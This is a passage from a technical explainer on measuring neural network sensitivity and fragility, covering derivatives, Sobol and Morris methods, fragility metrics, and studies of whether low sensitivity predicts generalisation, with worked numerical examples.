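A network's sensitivity to a very small change in an input is the derivative of its output with respect to that input, which can be calculated from the weights using the chain rule. In a network with one layer of units between its inputs and its output, unit j of that layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, aⱼ = Σᵢ vⱼᵢxᵢ, and outputs hⱼ = σ(aⱼ). Here σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output unit applies the same function to a weighted sum of the hⱼ, s = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ, so the network's output is y = σ(s).

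The slope of the logistic function is σ(a)(1 − σ(a)). To find the effect of input i, one multiplies the weights and slopes along each path from that input to the output, then adds up the paths:

∂y/∂xᵢ = y(1 − y) Σⱼ wⱼ hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) vⱼᵢ.

In a deeper network, each path has more weights and slopes to multiply. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can also compute these derivatives.

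A single logistic unit with the score 4x₁ − 2x₂ has only one path from x₁ to the output y, so the derivative of y with respect to x₁ is 4y(1 − y). At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 0.73 and the derivative is 0.79. At (2, 0.5) the output is 0.999 and the derivative is 0.004. The unit appears to be about 200 times less sensitive at the second point, although raising x₁ by one still adds 4 to the score. The table shows what happens as x₁ falls from 2 while x₂ stays at 0.5.

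| x₁ | Score | Output | Derivative in x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.79 |

Extrapolating from the derivative at x₁ = 2 gives a fall of 0.007 in the output as x₁ falls to 0. The output actually falls by 0.73, and the unit's answer flips. The derivative can therefore understate how sensitive a confident output is to larger changes in the input.

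Researchers call this the saturation problem. Taking the derivative of the score instead of the output solves it for a single unit, but in a larger network the units in earlier layers can saturate too. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes another remedy, integrated gradients. This method computes the derivative at many points between a chosen reference input and the actual input, multiplies each derivative by the step length, and adds up the results. In the example, going from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 2 in small steps gives 0.73, the true change.

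Ghorbani and colleagues also found that derivatives can themselves be fragile. Researchers often turn them into a map that shows how strongly a network's score responds to each pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs that a network had labelled correctly and searched for tiny changes that would keep the label but alter the map as much as possible. In their examples, the new photographs look the same as the old ones, but the map highlights parts of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant.

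Suppose, for example, that a score equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. At (0.51, 0.50) it responds only to small changes in x₁, and at (0.50, 0.51) only to small changes in x₂, although the score is 0.51 at both points. A complicated network has many such switches, so its most sensitive pixels may differ between two almost identical pictures.

Sensitivity analysis can also be done without derivatives. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) changed one pixel at a time in CIFAR-10 pictures and measured the effect on each of five blocks of layers in an image network. The scale of the effects was about a hundred times smaller in the last block than in the first. Miao and Matveev admit that they could draw few firm conclusions from the resulting maps. Their formula compares only the length of a block's output before and after the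 change, so it would miss a change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), because both have a length of 5.

### Varying the inputs over their whole range

Global sensitivity analysis covers the full range of every input instead of a single point. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), derivatives are useful as a first screen that takes little computation, for choosing which inputs to study more fully. But screening the logistic unit only at (2, 0.5) might lead someone to discard x₁, the more influential of its two inputs. Global methods reduce this risk by measuring at many points.

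Two common global methods are Morris screening and Sobol indices. A toy model with three inputs shows how they work:

f = 5x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃.

Each input is either +1 or −1, with equal probability and independently of the others. The last term is an interaction, because the effect of x₃ depends on x₂.

Morris screening changes one input at a time:

1. Pick a random combination of inputs and run the model.
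2. Change one input by a fixed step, run the model again, and divide the change in the output by the step. This is the input's elementary effect.
3. From the new point, change the next input, and continue until every input has changed once.
4. Repeat from other random starting points and average each input's effects.

In the toy model, moving x₁ from −1 to +1 is a step of 2 and always raises the output by 10, so its elementary effect is always 5. The effect of x₂ is 7 when x₃ is +1 and 1 when x₃ is −1, for an average of 4. The effect of x₃ is 3 or −3, depending on x₂, so it averages zero even though x₃ changes the output. As *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) explains, analysts therefore also average the absolute values of the effects. For x₃, this average is 3.

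For each starting point, Morris screening requires only one more model run than there are inputs. The hematopoiesis paper, which models how the body produces blood cells during an infection, uses this method because its model has many inputs. It notes that analysts often screen the inputs this way first, then apply the more precise Sobol method to those that remain.

Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) distinguishes an input's first-order index, which is the share of the variance that it explains individually, from its total-order index, which also includes its interactions with other inputs. For x₂ in the toy model, the calculation goes as follows:

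1. Find the variance of the output over all combinations of inputs. The average output is 0 and the variance is 5² + 4² + 3² = 50.
2. For the first-order index, fix x₂ and average the output over the other inputs. The average is 4 when x₂ is +1 and −4 when x₂ is −1. These two averages have a variance of 16, so the index is 16/50 = 0.32.
3. For the total-order index, fix the other inputs and let only x₂ vary. When x₃ is +1, the output moves 7 up or down, a variance of 49. When x₃ is −1, it moves 1 up or down, a variance of 1. The average variance is 25, so the index is 25/50 = 0.50.

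The table compares the results of both methods.

| Input | Average effect | Average effect without signs | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x₂ | 4 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| x₃ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.18 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.82, and the remaining 0.18 of the variance comes from x₂ and x₃ acting together. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would drop x₃, although changing it always moves the output by 6.

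For a real model, analysts usually estimate the indices from random samples. In the pick-freeze method, they run the model on n random combinations of inputs. Then, for each input, they keep its n values, draw new values for all the others, and run the model again. If the two sets of outputs tend to rise and fall together, the input they share must be responsible. According to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), a model with p inputs needs (p + 1)n runs to estimate all the first-order indices, but 2ᵖn runs to estimate the indices of every combination of inputs. With eight inputs, these come to 9n and 256n runs.

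Miao and Matveev applied the Sobol method to a network that uses eight inputs from a patient's medical data to predict whether the patient has diabetes. The network had ten units in its middle layer and was right for 82.5 per cent of 200 test patients. They tried sample sizes from 128 to 65,536, and the indices settled as the sample grew. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices. A network that they trained on only these three inputs and insulin was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent for one trained on the other four inputs.

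The indices were therefore a good guide to which inputs the engineers could leave out. But they describe the network rather than the disease, and a network that had learned a wrong rule would have equally definite indices. The evidence that these four inputs help predict diabetes comes from the accuracy figures, which were measured in a separate test.

Miao and Matveev consider the Sobol method practically impossible to apply to large image networks. The pick-freeze method, with a sample of 65,536, would need about 200 million runs to compute just the first-order indices for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Computing the indices for every combination of inputs would require a number of runs more than 900 digits long.

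More computing power would not solve the whole problem because, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out, Sobol indices require independent inputs and a single number as output. An analyst can meet the second condition by choosing one score, but photographs don't meet the first, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Drawing each pixel independently would produce something like television static, so the indices would describe how the network responds to pictures it will hardly ever receive.

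A surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, can reduce the computation needed. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) uses a polynomial whose terms are uncorrelated, so the variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, suitably scaled, as it was for 5, 4 and 3 in the toy model. But the indices are accurate only if the surrogate imitates the network well, and a smooth polynomial may miss the sudden jumps that make a classifier fragile.

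Analysts can treat weights as inputs too. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimates a first-order index for each of a network's 10,696 weights and classes 209 of them as relevant. The ten largest indices add up to 0.52. Storing the relevant weights more precisely should make the network's output steadier. Widrow had a similar concern in the 1960s. The estimates are noisy, however. With a looser cut-off, the selected indices add up to 1.14, although true first-order indices cannot total more than 1.

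### Fragility relative to predicted probabilities

Some researchers have designed measures specifically for the fragility of networks. Shu and Zhu wanted to compare changes to a picture with changes to a network's weights in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Ordinary derivatives are unsuitable for this because they depend on the units. If brightness is recorded on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every derivative with respect to brightness becomes 255 times smaller, though the network gives the same answers.

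Shu and Zhu measure the size of a perturbation by how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities. They choose a quantity of interest, such as −log P, where P is the probability the network gives to a certain label. Their influence measure is the squared change in this quantity divided by the squared size of the perturbation, for a very small perturbation in the direction that maximizes this ratio. The result is the same in any units.

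The logistic unit shows what this leaves out. Let P be the probability that it gives to its own answer. Changing x₁ by a tiny amount t changes −log P by 4(1 − P)t, ignoring the sign, and the size of this perturbation is 4t√(P(1 − P)). Dividing one by the other and squaring gives

(1 − P)/P.

The weight of 4 cancels out for x₁, as does the weight of 2 for x₂, so both inputs have the same influence even though x₁ moves the score twice as fast. The influence is 0.37 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.0009 at (2, 0.5), so a confident output still hides sensitivity.

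The same formula applies to any number of classes, as long as the perturbation can shift their probabilities in every possible combination. Changes to thousands of pixels or weights can usually do this. The influence measure for a whole picture or a whole network is then just another way of expressing confidence. At 90 per cent confidence, the Air Force's missile detector would have had a low influence of 0.11 despite its many mistakes.

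Shu and Zhu compared the image networks ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10. ResNet50 labelled 88.7 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and a tenth of these pictures had an influence above 0.343. For DenseNet121, the figures were 91.2 per cent and 0.097. Shu and Zhu prefer DenseNet121 for both its accuracy and its lower sensitivity. But if the formula holds for these networks, the two influence values correspond to confidence levels of 74 and 91 per cent, so DenseNet121's lower sensitivity may only reflect its higher confidence.

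The measure can be more informative about single pixels, because a single pixel cannot shift ten probabilities in every combination. In two examples, slightly changing the pixel with the highest influence sharply altered ResNet50's prediction.

In *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks*, Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero (2026) define "pixel fragility" as how far a single pixel must change for the opposite class to score as high as the network's current answer. The smaller the value, the more fragile the pixel. Calculating it takes little computation because a single unit in each layer determines the result in max-plus networks, which are an unusual type. They tested the measure on small chest X-rays by greying out pixels, starting with the most fragile. The network's average confidence fell from 0.8 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 of a guess. The pixels the measure picked out did matter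 to the network, but the calculation doesn't work for ordinary networks.

### Accuracy lost as weights disappear

In *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (2023), Pravin, Martino and colleagues measure fragility by how much accuracy a network keeps as they remove its weights. They set all weights below a threshold to zero, test the network, then raise the threshold and repeat, in 25 steps. At each step they divide the accuracy by the intact network's accuracy and subtract the share of weights left. They then multiply each difference by the step size and add up the results.

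A negative total means the weights are fragile, and a total near zero means they are robust. Pravin and colleagues call weights with a positive total "antifragile", a word Taleb introduced for things that benefit from stress. The table shows an example with four steps of 0.25.

| Weights left | Accuracy kept by network A | Difference | Accuracy kept by network B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
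| 75% | 98% | +0.23 | 60% | −0.15 |
| 50% | 90% | +0.40 | 20% | −0.30 |
| 25% | 40% | +0.15 | 15% | −0.10 |
| 0% | 10% | +0.10 | 10% | +0.10 |
| Total × 0.25 | | +0.22 | | −0.11 |

Network A counts as antifragile even though removing weights never improved it. It only lost accuracy more slowly than it lost weights.

Pravin and colleagues tested four types of network on three image datasets. The first and last layers were consistently fragile. In ResNet-18, they could remove every weight from some middle layers with only a slight loss of accuracy. They attribute this to the normalisation layers that follow, which store averages from training and still pass on some information. The score therefore depends heavily on how many unnecessary weights a network has. A compact network would get a worse score than an equally accurate one with thousands of spare weights, although users of either would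 seldom have a reason to delete any.

They also repeated the procedure on attacked pictures and subtracted the results for ordinary ones. A negative difference means, by their formula, that the network did worse under attack, but they explain it as meaning the opposite. They then retrained networks while leaving the fragile layers unchanged, and these networks resisted attacks better than those with ordinary training. Because of the inconsistency, it isn't clear which layers benefited from being left alone.

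### Fragility as harm from variability

A coffee cup survives thousands of small knocks but breaks after one hard knock, so a shock ten times as strong does more than ten times the harm. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) bases its definition of fragility on this disproportionate harm. If harm rises faster than stress, a mixture of mild and severe conditions does more damage than constant conditions with the same average, so variability harms fragile things.

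Suppose that a road-sign reader correctly reads the following number of signs in every 100.

| Fog level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs read correctly | 99 | 98 | 90 | 60 | 20 |

It reads 90 in constant fog of level 2, an average of 79 if the fog alternates daily between levels 1 and 3, and an average of 59.5 if the fog alternates between levels 0 and 4. The average fog level is 2 in all three cases.

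To turn this into a number, Taleb and Douady describe the possible outcomes x by their probability density f(x) and choose a central value Ω and a lower threshold K. They define

s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, over all x below Ω,

ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, over all x below K.

The first quantity, s⁻, is the average distance by which outcomes fall short of the centre, counting zero for those above it. The second, ξ, is the same average but counts zero for every outcome above K. Fragility is ∂ξ/∂s⁻, the increase in serious shortfalls for each unit of extra spread on the bad side. Taleb and Douady also measure how ξ changes with the spread of an outside source of stress, which they call inherited fragility.

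For the sign reader, the source of stress is fog, the central outcome is 90 signs and the threshold is 70. When the fog alternates between levels 1 and 3, it is one level worse than average half the time, so its spread on the bad side is 0.5. The reader falls 30 signs short on the foggier days, which gives an average serious shortfall of 15. When the fog alternates between levels 0 and 4, the spread is 1 and the average serious shortfall is 35. The inherited fragility is therefore (35 − 15)/(1 − 0.5) = 40 signs per level of spread. A reader that scored 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80 at the five fog levels would never fall below 70, so its fragility at this threshold would be zero.

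Taleb and Douady's definition accounts for how conditions vary in use, unlike a derivative at one point. It also requires someone to decide what counts as a serious failure. The distribution of conditions is often unknown, but they propose a simple check that doesn't require it, based on whether harm accelerates as stress increases. For the sign reader, it would be enough to compare the 90 signs at fog level 2 with 79, the average for levels 1 and 3. They claim their method works better than ordinary stress testing.

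| Measure | What changes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Influence measure | Pixels or weights, very slightly | The change in −log P, relative to the change in predicted probabilities |
| Pixel fragility | One pixel | How far it must change for the opposite class to draw level |
| Weight-removal score | Weights, which disappear in steps | Accuracy kept, compared with the share of weights left |
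| Taleb and Douady's fragility | The spread of conditions | Extra shortfall below a chosen threshold |

Only the last two measures in the table always count failures, and even they can miss a system that fails all the time. A sign reader that misreads every sign in any weather cannot get worse when the fog becomes more variable, so its inherited fragility is zero. The weight-removal score has a similar gap because it compares a network only with its own accuracy before any weights were removed. A network that is right 20 per cent of the time both before and after losing half its weights would look antifragile at that step.

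## Does low sensitivity predict low error on new inputs?

Measuring a network's sensitivity doesn't require knowing the right answers, but low sensitivity could still be a useful sign of competence if networks that have it usually make few mistakes. The relevant mistakes are measured by generalisation error, a trained network's expected error on new inputs from the same distribution as its training examples. A reliable link between the two would let engineers rank networks without labelled test data. The book on sensitivity analysis that Karlapalem cites contains a mathematical argument for such a link, and other researchers have since looked for it in thousands of trained networks.

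### A bound that holds near the training examples

The chapter *Localized Generalization Error Model* (Yeung, Cloete and colleagues, 2009) describes a model from 2007 that gives an upper limit on a network's error. Earlier limits were usually very loose because they covered every possible input. The localised model covers only inputs close to the training examples. *Localized generalization error model and its applications to supervised pattern classification problems* (Ng, 2006) justifies this restriction on the grounds that nobody should expect a classifier to recognise samples totally different from those it learned from.

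The engineer first chooses a distance Q. The Q-neighbourhood of a training example x contains every input x + Δx whose values each differ from the corresponding value in x by at most Q. If each input has two values, the neighbourhood is a square centred on x with sides of length 2Q.

Let f(x) be the network's output and F(x) the right output. At a nearby input, the network's error has three parts:

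f(x + Δx) − F(x + Δx) = [f(x + Δx) − f(x)] + [f(x) − F(x)] + [F(x) − F(x + Δx)].

The first bracket is the change in the network's output, which is what sensitivity measures. The second is the network's error on the training example. The third is the change in the right answer, as when Liebman's wife shut the glass door. The training data contains no information about the third bracket, so the model assumes the worst. The typical size of a sum (the square root of its mean square) is never more than the typical sizes of its parts added together. With an allowance for chance in the choice of training examples, this gives the bound

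error near the training examples ≤ (√R + √E + A)² + B√(ln η / (−2N)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Left-hand side | Mean squared error over the Q-neighbourhoods of all the training examples |
| R | Mean squared error on the training examples themselves |
| E | Stochastic sensitivity measure: the mean squared change in output when inputs move at random within their neighbourhoods |
| A | Largest possible difference between two outputs |
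| B | Largest possible mean squared error |
| N | Number of training examples |
| η | Probability that the bound fails |

Suppose a network has one output between 0 and 1, so A and B are both 1. It was trained on 1,000 examples, with R = 0.01 and E = 0.0025, and the engineer accepts a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails. The bound is (0.1 + 0.05 + 1)² + 0.039 = 1.36. A squared error can't exceed 1 here, so the bound is uninformative. It would be 1.04 even for a network with no training error and no sensitivity.

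The bound is uninformative because of A. If the engineer knew that the right answer never changes within a neighbourhood, the third bracket would be zero and the bound would fall to 0.15² + 0.039 = 0.06, which is informative. But that knowledge has to come from outside the network.

The formula is more useful for comparing networks. A, B and N are the same for all networks that learn the same task from the same examples, so their ranking depends only on √R + √E. The table shows three invented networks.

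| Network | √R | √E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the examples closely but changes abruptly | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Fits less closely and changes gently | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Always outputs 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The second network has the best R, although it makes larger errors in training. The third has the worst R despite having the lowest possible sensitivity, because R depends on how its outputs compare with the right answers.

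Ng's thesis uses the model to choose a network's design. The engineer sets a limit on the bound and picks the design that stays within it over the largest neighbourhoods. The model's inventors reported that on 17 standard data sets this produced networks with fewer units and better test accuracy than cross-validation, the usual method, which repeatedly holds back some labelled examples for testing.

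The bound does not apply to inputs outside the neighbourhoods. Yeung (2009), in *Sensitivity Based Generalization Error for Supervised Learning Problems*, calls it unreasonable to require accuracy on points "far away" from the training examples. That is a fair standard for the classifier, but the Air Force needed to know how well its missile detector, trained on oblique images, would work on overhead ones, and no small neighbourhood of an oblique image contains an overhead one. Different photographs are usually so far apart by this measure that a neighbourhood with a small Q will rarely contain a new photograph, even one from the same collection.

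An application to household sensors has a similar gap. In *Radial Basis Function Neural Network with Localized Stochastic-Sensitive Autoencoder* (2020), Ng, Xu and colleagues built a network to recognise activities such as showering or preparing dinner from sensors on doors and furniture. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, to keep √R + √E low. They estimated E by moving each training example to 50 points spread evenly over its neighbourhood. But each sensor reports only 0 or 1, so a fault changes its value by 1. Unless Q is at least 1, the neighbourhood contains no possible set of readings except the training example itself.

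On all four data sets, the complete system was still the most accurate of the methods compared, with accuracy from 86.3 to 98.4 per cent. Training a network to be less sensitive may therefore improve accuracy even where the bound covers no real inputs, although the autoencoder could also have helped for other reasons.

Newer theory has not produced a firm guarantee either. Rácz, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization dependent generalization bound for ReLU networks*, bound the difference between a network's training error and its true error. Their bound depends on how strongly the gradients used in training respond to small changes in the input. They acknowledge that it isn't tight, and one of its terms doesn't shrink as the number of training examples grows. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, show that earlier bounds based on robustness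 are vacuous for the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error. This makes those earlier bounds a poor test of competence.

Theorists still pursue the idea. The thesis *From Parsimony To Local Sensitivity* (2025) treats sensitivity as the quantity that governs both generalisation and resistance to attack, and proposes a local measure of it that depends on the data.

### Thousands of networks with perfect training scores

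The experimental evidence is more encouraging. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured sensitivity by the norm of the Jacobian. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every input, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, a network might have two inputs and two classes, "cat" and "dog". If the probability of "cat" has derivatives of 0.3 and 0.4 with respect to the inputs, the probability of "dog" must have derivatives of −0.3 and −0.4, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The squares of the four derivatives add up to 0.5, so the norm is about 0.71. Adding small random noise with variance v to each input then moves the probabilities by an average squared distance of about 0.5v, so the norm measures average-case sensitivity.

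Novak and colleagues first checked where trained networks are sensitive. In networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, they measured the norm along a closed curve through the space of possible images. The curve passed through three training digits, with blends of the digits in between. The norm dropped sharply near each real digit and rose again between them. It stayed about the same along curves far from real digits. Researchers therefore need to measure sensitivity near real images.

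They then trained pairs of networks that differed in one respect, such as whether the training labels were correct or random. A large network can memorise random labels perfectly, but it learns nothing that applies to new pictures. In each comparison, the change that improved generalisation also lowered the Jacobian norm. These changes included using correct labels, adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training pictures, and updating the weights after each small batch instead of after the whole collection.

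In the largest experiment, Novak and colleagues trained more than 335,000 networks with randomly chosen sizes, learning rates and other settings. They analysed those that labelled all or nearly all of their training pictures correctly, including 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10. Networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, which is the difference between accuracy on training pictures and accuracy on new ones. Because training accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect, the gap was roughly equal to the error rate on new pictures.

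The number of weights was a much worse predictor of error on new inputs. The network that generalised best on CIFAR-10 had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest network that could fit the training pictures. It should have done badly according to the traditional view that simpler models generalise better.

This is good but limited evidence for Karlapalem's proposal. All the networks were fully connected, an old-fashioned design for image recognition in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. More importantly, Novak and colleagues had already used the training labels to exclude every network that hadn't learned its examples, which would rule out any network that ignores its input. They showed that sensitivity helps to separate good networks from bad ones among those that remained.

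They also warn against applying the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where a small change in the input may change the right answer. Low sensitivity helps in image classification because small changes to a photograph seldom change what it shows.

For individual pictures, a high Jacobian norm indicates an error more reliably than a low norm indicates a correct answer. Pictures with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified pictures had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. This is because the saturation described earlier can lower the norm just as much when the network is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

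### Why sensitivity follows part of the error

Suppose the right output for some input is 10, and two copies of a network, trained from different random starting weights, give 11 and 13. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. This average is the sum of the squared bias, which comes from the error all the copies share, and the variance, which comes from the differences between copies. The copies' mean output is 12, which is 2 too high, so the squared bias is 4. Each copy is 1 away from that mean, so the variance is 1. If the labels contain random errors, these add a third component.

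Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, argue that sensitivity measures the variance in the bias-variance decomposition of the loss. They add random noise to a picture and record the change in each class's score, taken before the softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities. They then average the changes over the classes. Their sensitivity, S, is the variance of this average over many pictures and noise samples.

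The link to variance is easiest to see in a network with a single output, y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where d is the number of inputs:

1. Suppose that training gives each copy of the network independent random weights with an average of 0 and a variance of σ_w².
2. If the inputs have a mean square of σ_x², the outputs of the copies have a variance of dσ_w²σ_x².
3. If the noise in each input has a variance of σ_ε², it changes the output by an amount with a variance of dσ_w²σ_ε².
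4. The quantity in step 3 is S. Dividing step 2 by step 3 shows that the variance between copies is S multiplied by σ_x²/σ_ε².

Large weights thus increase both the disagreement between copies and the effect of noise. The same ratio holds for deeper networks of a common type, as long as their units add no constants to their weighted sums. Each unit in these networks outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise.

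Forouzesh and colleagues then assume that the bias is negligible and convert the variance into the cross-entropy loss L, which is the average of −log P over the test pictures, where P is the probability the network gives to the right class. For K classes,

L ≈ √(½ × (K − 1)/K × S × σ_x²/σ_ε²).

With ten classes, inputs of typical size 0.5, noise of typical size 0.1 and S = 0.01, the predicted loss is 0.34. Quadrupling S doubles the predicted loss.

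They call these approximations crude, and the weights of a trained network are certainly not independent random numbers. But some of the formula's predictions were successful. It implies that a network with four layers of 500 units should have almost the same sensitivity before training as one with five layers of 165 units. After training, the two networks still had the same sensitivity and also had the same test loss.

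If both copies in the example had given 12, the variance would have been zero, but the squared error would still have been 4. Sensitivity does not measure mistakes that every copy makes. Forouzesh and colleagues estimate the bias from the training loss, which was close to zero for their networks. That estimate is reasonable when training data is plentiful, but a network can fit a few examples perfectly and still be systematically wrong about the rest. Their formula matched the results poorly for some networks trained on only 1,000 pictures, and better when they added more.

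A bias can persist no matter how much training data is added if all of it has the same flaw. If every training picture of a cow shows grass, all the copies of the network may learn to look for grass. They will then agree on the same wrong answer for a cow on a beach.

### From 0.97 to 0.12

In their first comparison, Forouzesh and colleagues trained several kinds of image network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on the full test set. The logarithms of sensitivity and test loss had a correlation of 0.97, so a straight line accounted for 94 per cent of the variation.

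The relationship was much weaker in a second comparison, which used models from two standard families of image network, VGG and ResNet, with test accuracies of up to 87 per cent. The table shows each measure's correlation with test loss.

| Measure | Before the softmax | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Response to random noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Even the best of these correlations, 0.65, corresponds to only 42 per cent of the variation. One likely reason for the drop is that the first comparison included very different designs and ways of setting the starting weights, so both sensitivity and loss varied widely. An engineer usually chooses between fairly similar networks that all work reasonably well, so 0.65 is the more realistic figure in practice.

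The Jacobian norm after the softmax came last, whereas Novak and colleagues had found it a better predictor than the norm before the softmax. Forouzesh and colleagues blame confident mistakes, for which the norm after the softmax is misleadingly low. The results may also differ because the two groups predicted different quantities. Novak and colleagues predicted the gap in accuracy, which depends only on which class gets the highest score, while Forouzesh and colleagues predicted the loss, which also depends on how large the scores are.

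This difference can matter a lot. For example, two classifiers might choose between two classes and be right on the same 90 per cent of pictures. The first always scores its chosen class 6 points above the other. The second's scores are the first's divided by 3, so its chosen class always leads by 2 points.

| | Lead of 6 points | Lead of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 10% | 10% |
| Confidence in each answer | 99.8% | 88% |
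| Cross-entropy loss | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Relative sensitivity S | 9 | 1 |

The second classifier has a ninth of the first's sensitivity and about half its loss, but the two make exactly the same mistakes. The second classifier's confidence matches its accuracy better, which helps only people who use its confidence as well as its answers.

This problem occurs in practice with handwritten digits. Forouzesh and colleagues compared small networks trained on part of the MNIST collection. Sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 with loss but −0.76 with the share of digits misread, so less sensitive networks tended to make more mistakes. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number so that its confidence matches its accuracy better. The correlation between sensitivity and mistakes became 0.09, which is close to zero. In this experiment, sensitivity predicted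 how heavily the loss would penalize a network's confidence but hardly predicted how often the network would be wrong.

Another weakness of their definition of S is that it averages the score changes over all classes before taking the variance, so opposite changes cancel. If noise always lowers the score for "cat" by 0.1 and raises the score for "dog" by 0.1, the average change is zero, even though a narrow preference for "cat" has become one for "dog". If noise raises both scores by 0.1, S counts the change even though the probabilities stay the same. This isn't a problem when the scores respond independently, as the derivation assumes, but a real network's scores may not.

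Sensitivity can even predict loss before a network has learned anything. Forouzesh and colleagues measured the sensitivity of networks with random weights, then trained them, and found that it was strongly linked to their final test loss. The link held only when they drew all the starting weights from the same standard normal distribution and used none of the common techniques for improving generalisation. The result could save time in choosing a design. But an untrained network has no competence, so its sensitivity must reflect how the design tends to behave. Its sensitivity would be the same even if the engineer were about to train it on random labels.

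### Different weights, same answers

Measures of sensitivity to a network's weights have a problem that measures of sensitivity to its inputs do not. For example, suppose a network has one input x and one unit between input and output. The unit multiplies x by a weight u and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is the unit's value times a second weight, w. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing w by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input.

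| | u = 1, w = 1 | u = 10, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in output if u grows by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Change in output if w grows by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The second version looks ten times as fragile to changes in w, but both versions are right equally often. Laurent Dinh and others raised this objection in 2017 to the idea that networks generalise well if their loss is "flat", meaning it rises slowly as the weights change. Rescaling the weights can make the loss look arbitrarily steep in some directions without changing any prediction.

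The same trick would affect the weight-removal score of Pravin and colleagues. Removing all weights below 0.5 leaves the first version unchanged but reduces the second's output to zero. One remedy is to measure changes relative to each weight's size, since increasing either weight by 10 per cent raises the output by 10 per cent in both versions. Shu and Zhu's influence measure also avoids the problem, because it measures the size of a perturbation by how much the predicted probabilities change.

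The difference between the versions matters in practice if the weights will change by a fixed amount. On a chip that stores every weight with an error of up to 0.1, the second version would be much less dependable. But being less dependable on that chip doesn't show that the network has learned its task less well.

Input sensitivity is the same in both versions because it depends only on the outputs. It still depends on the scale of the outputs, as in the earlier example of two classifiers with leads of 6 and 2 points. Forouzesh and colleagues point out that it also depends on the scale of the inputs, so networks can be compared fairly only on the same input data.

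Correlations across a mixed group of networks can also mislead. Forouzesh and colleagues note that module criticality, a measure based on how far a network's weights have moved from their starting values, correlates positively with generalisation among networks of different designs but negatively among networks that share a design and differ only in width. The overall trend would therefore be a poor guide for an engineer choosing a width.

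Yiding Jiang and others (2020) compared more than 40 proposed predictors of generalisation on over 10,000 image networks, changing the training settings systematically. They tested whether each predictor and the generalisation gap moved together when only one setting changed, which is closer to testing for a cause than a single overall correlation is. Several well-known predictors failed, including some based on the size of the weights. Some measures of flatness did comparatively well, even though rescaling the weights can change these measures without changing the network's outputs. This may be because ordinary training doesn't rescale weights in such contrived ways. Forouzesh and colleagues cite this comparison when they caution that their own correlations do not show that low sensitivity causes good generalisation.

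### A classifier that is steady and always wrong

Sensitivity alone does not measure competence. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has no sensitivity to its input, but it is wrong on 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures, because only a tenth of them show cats.

Requiring a network to give varied answers might exclude such cases, but it would not exclude a network that is wrong on every input. Suppose a classifier labels all ten CIFAR-10 classes perfectly, and someone rewires its outputs so that it labels cats as dogs, dogs as frogs, and so on through all ten classes. Its accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero, but the same ten scores respond to every perturbation as before, under different labels. The Jacobian has the same entries in a different order, so its norm is unchanged, as are the average change in the scores and S. The classifier is just as confident as before, and the same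 attacks change its answers.

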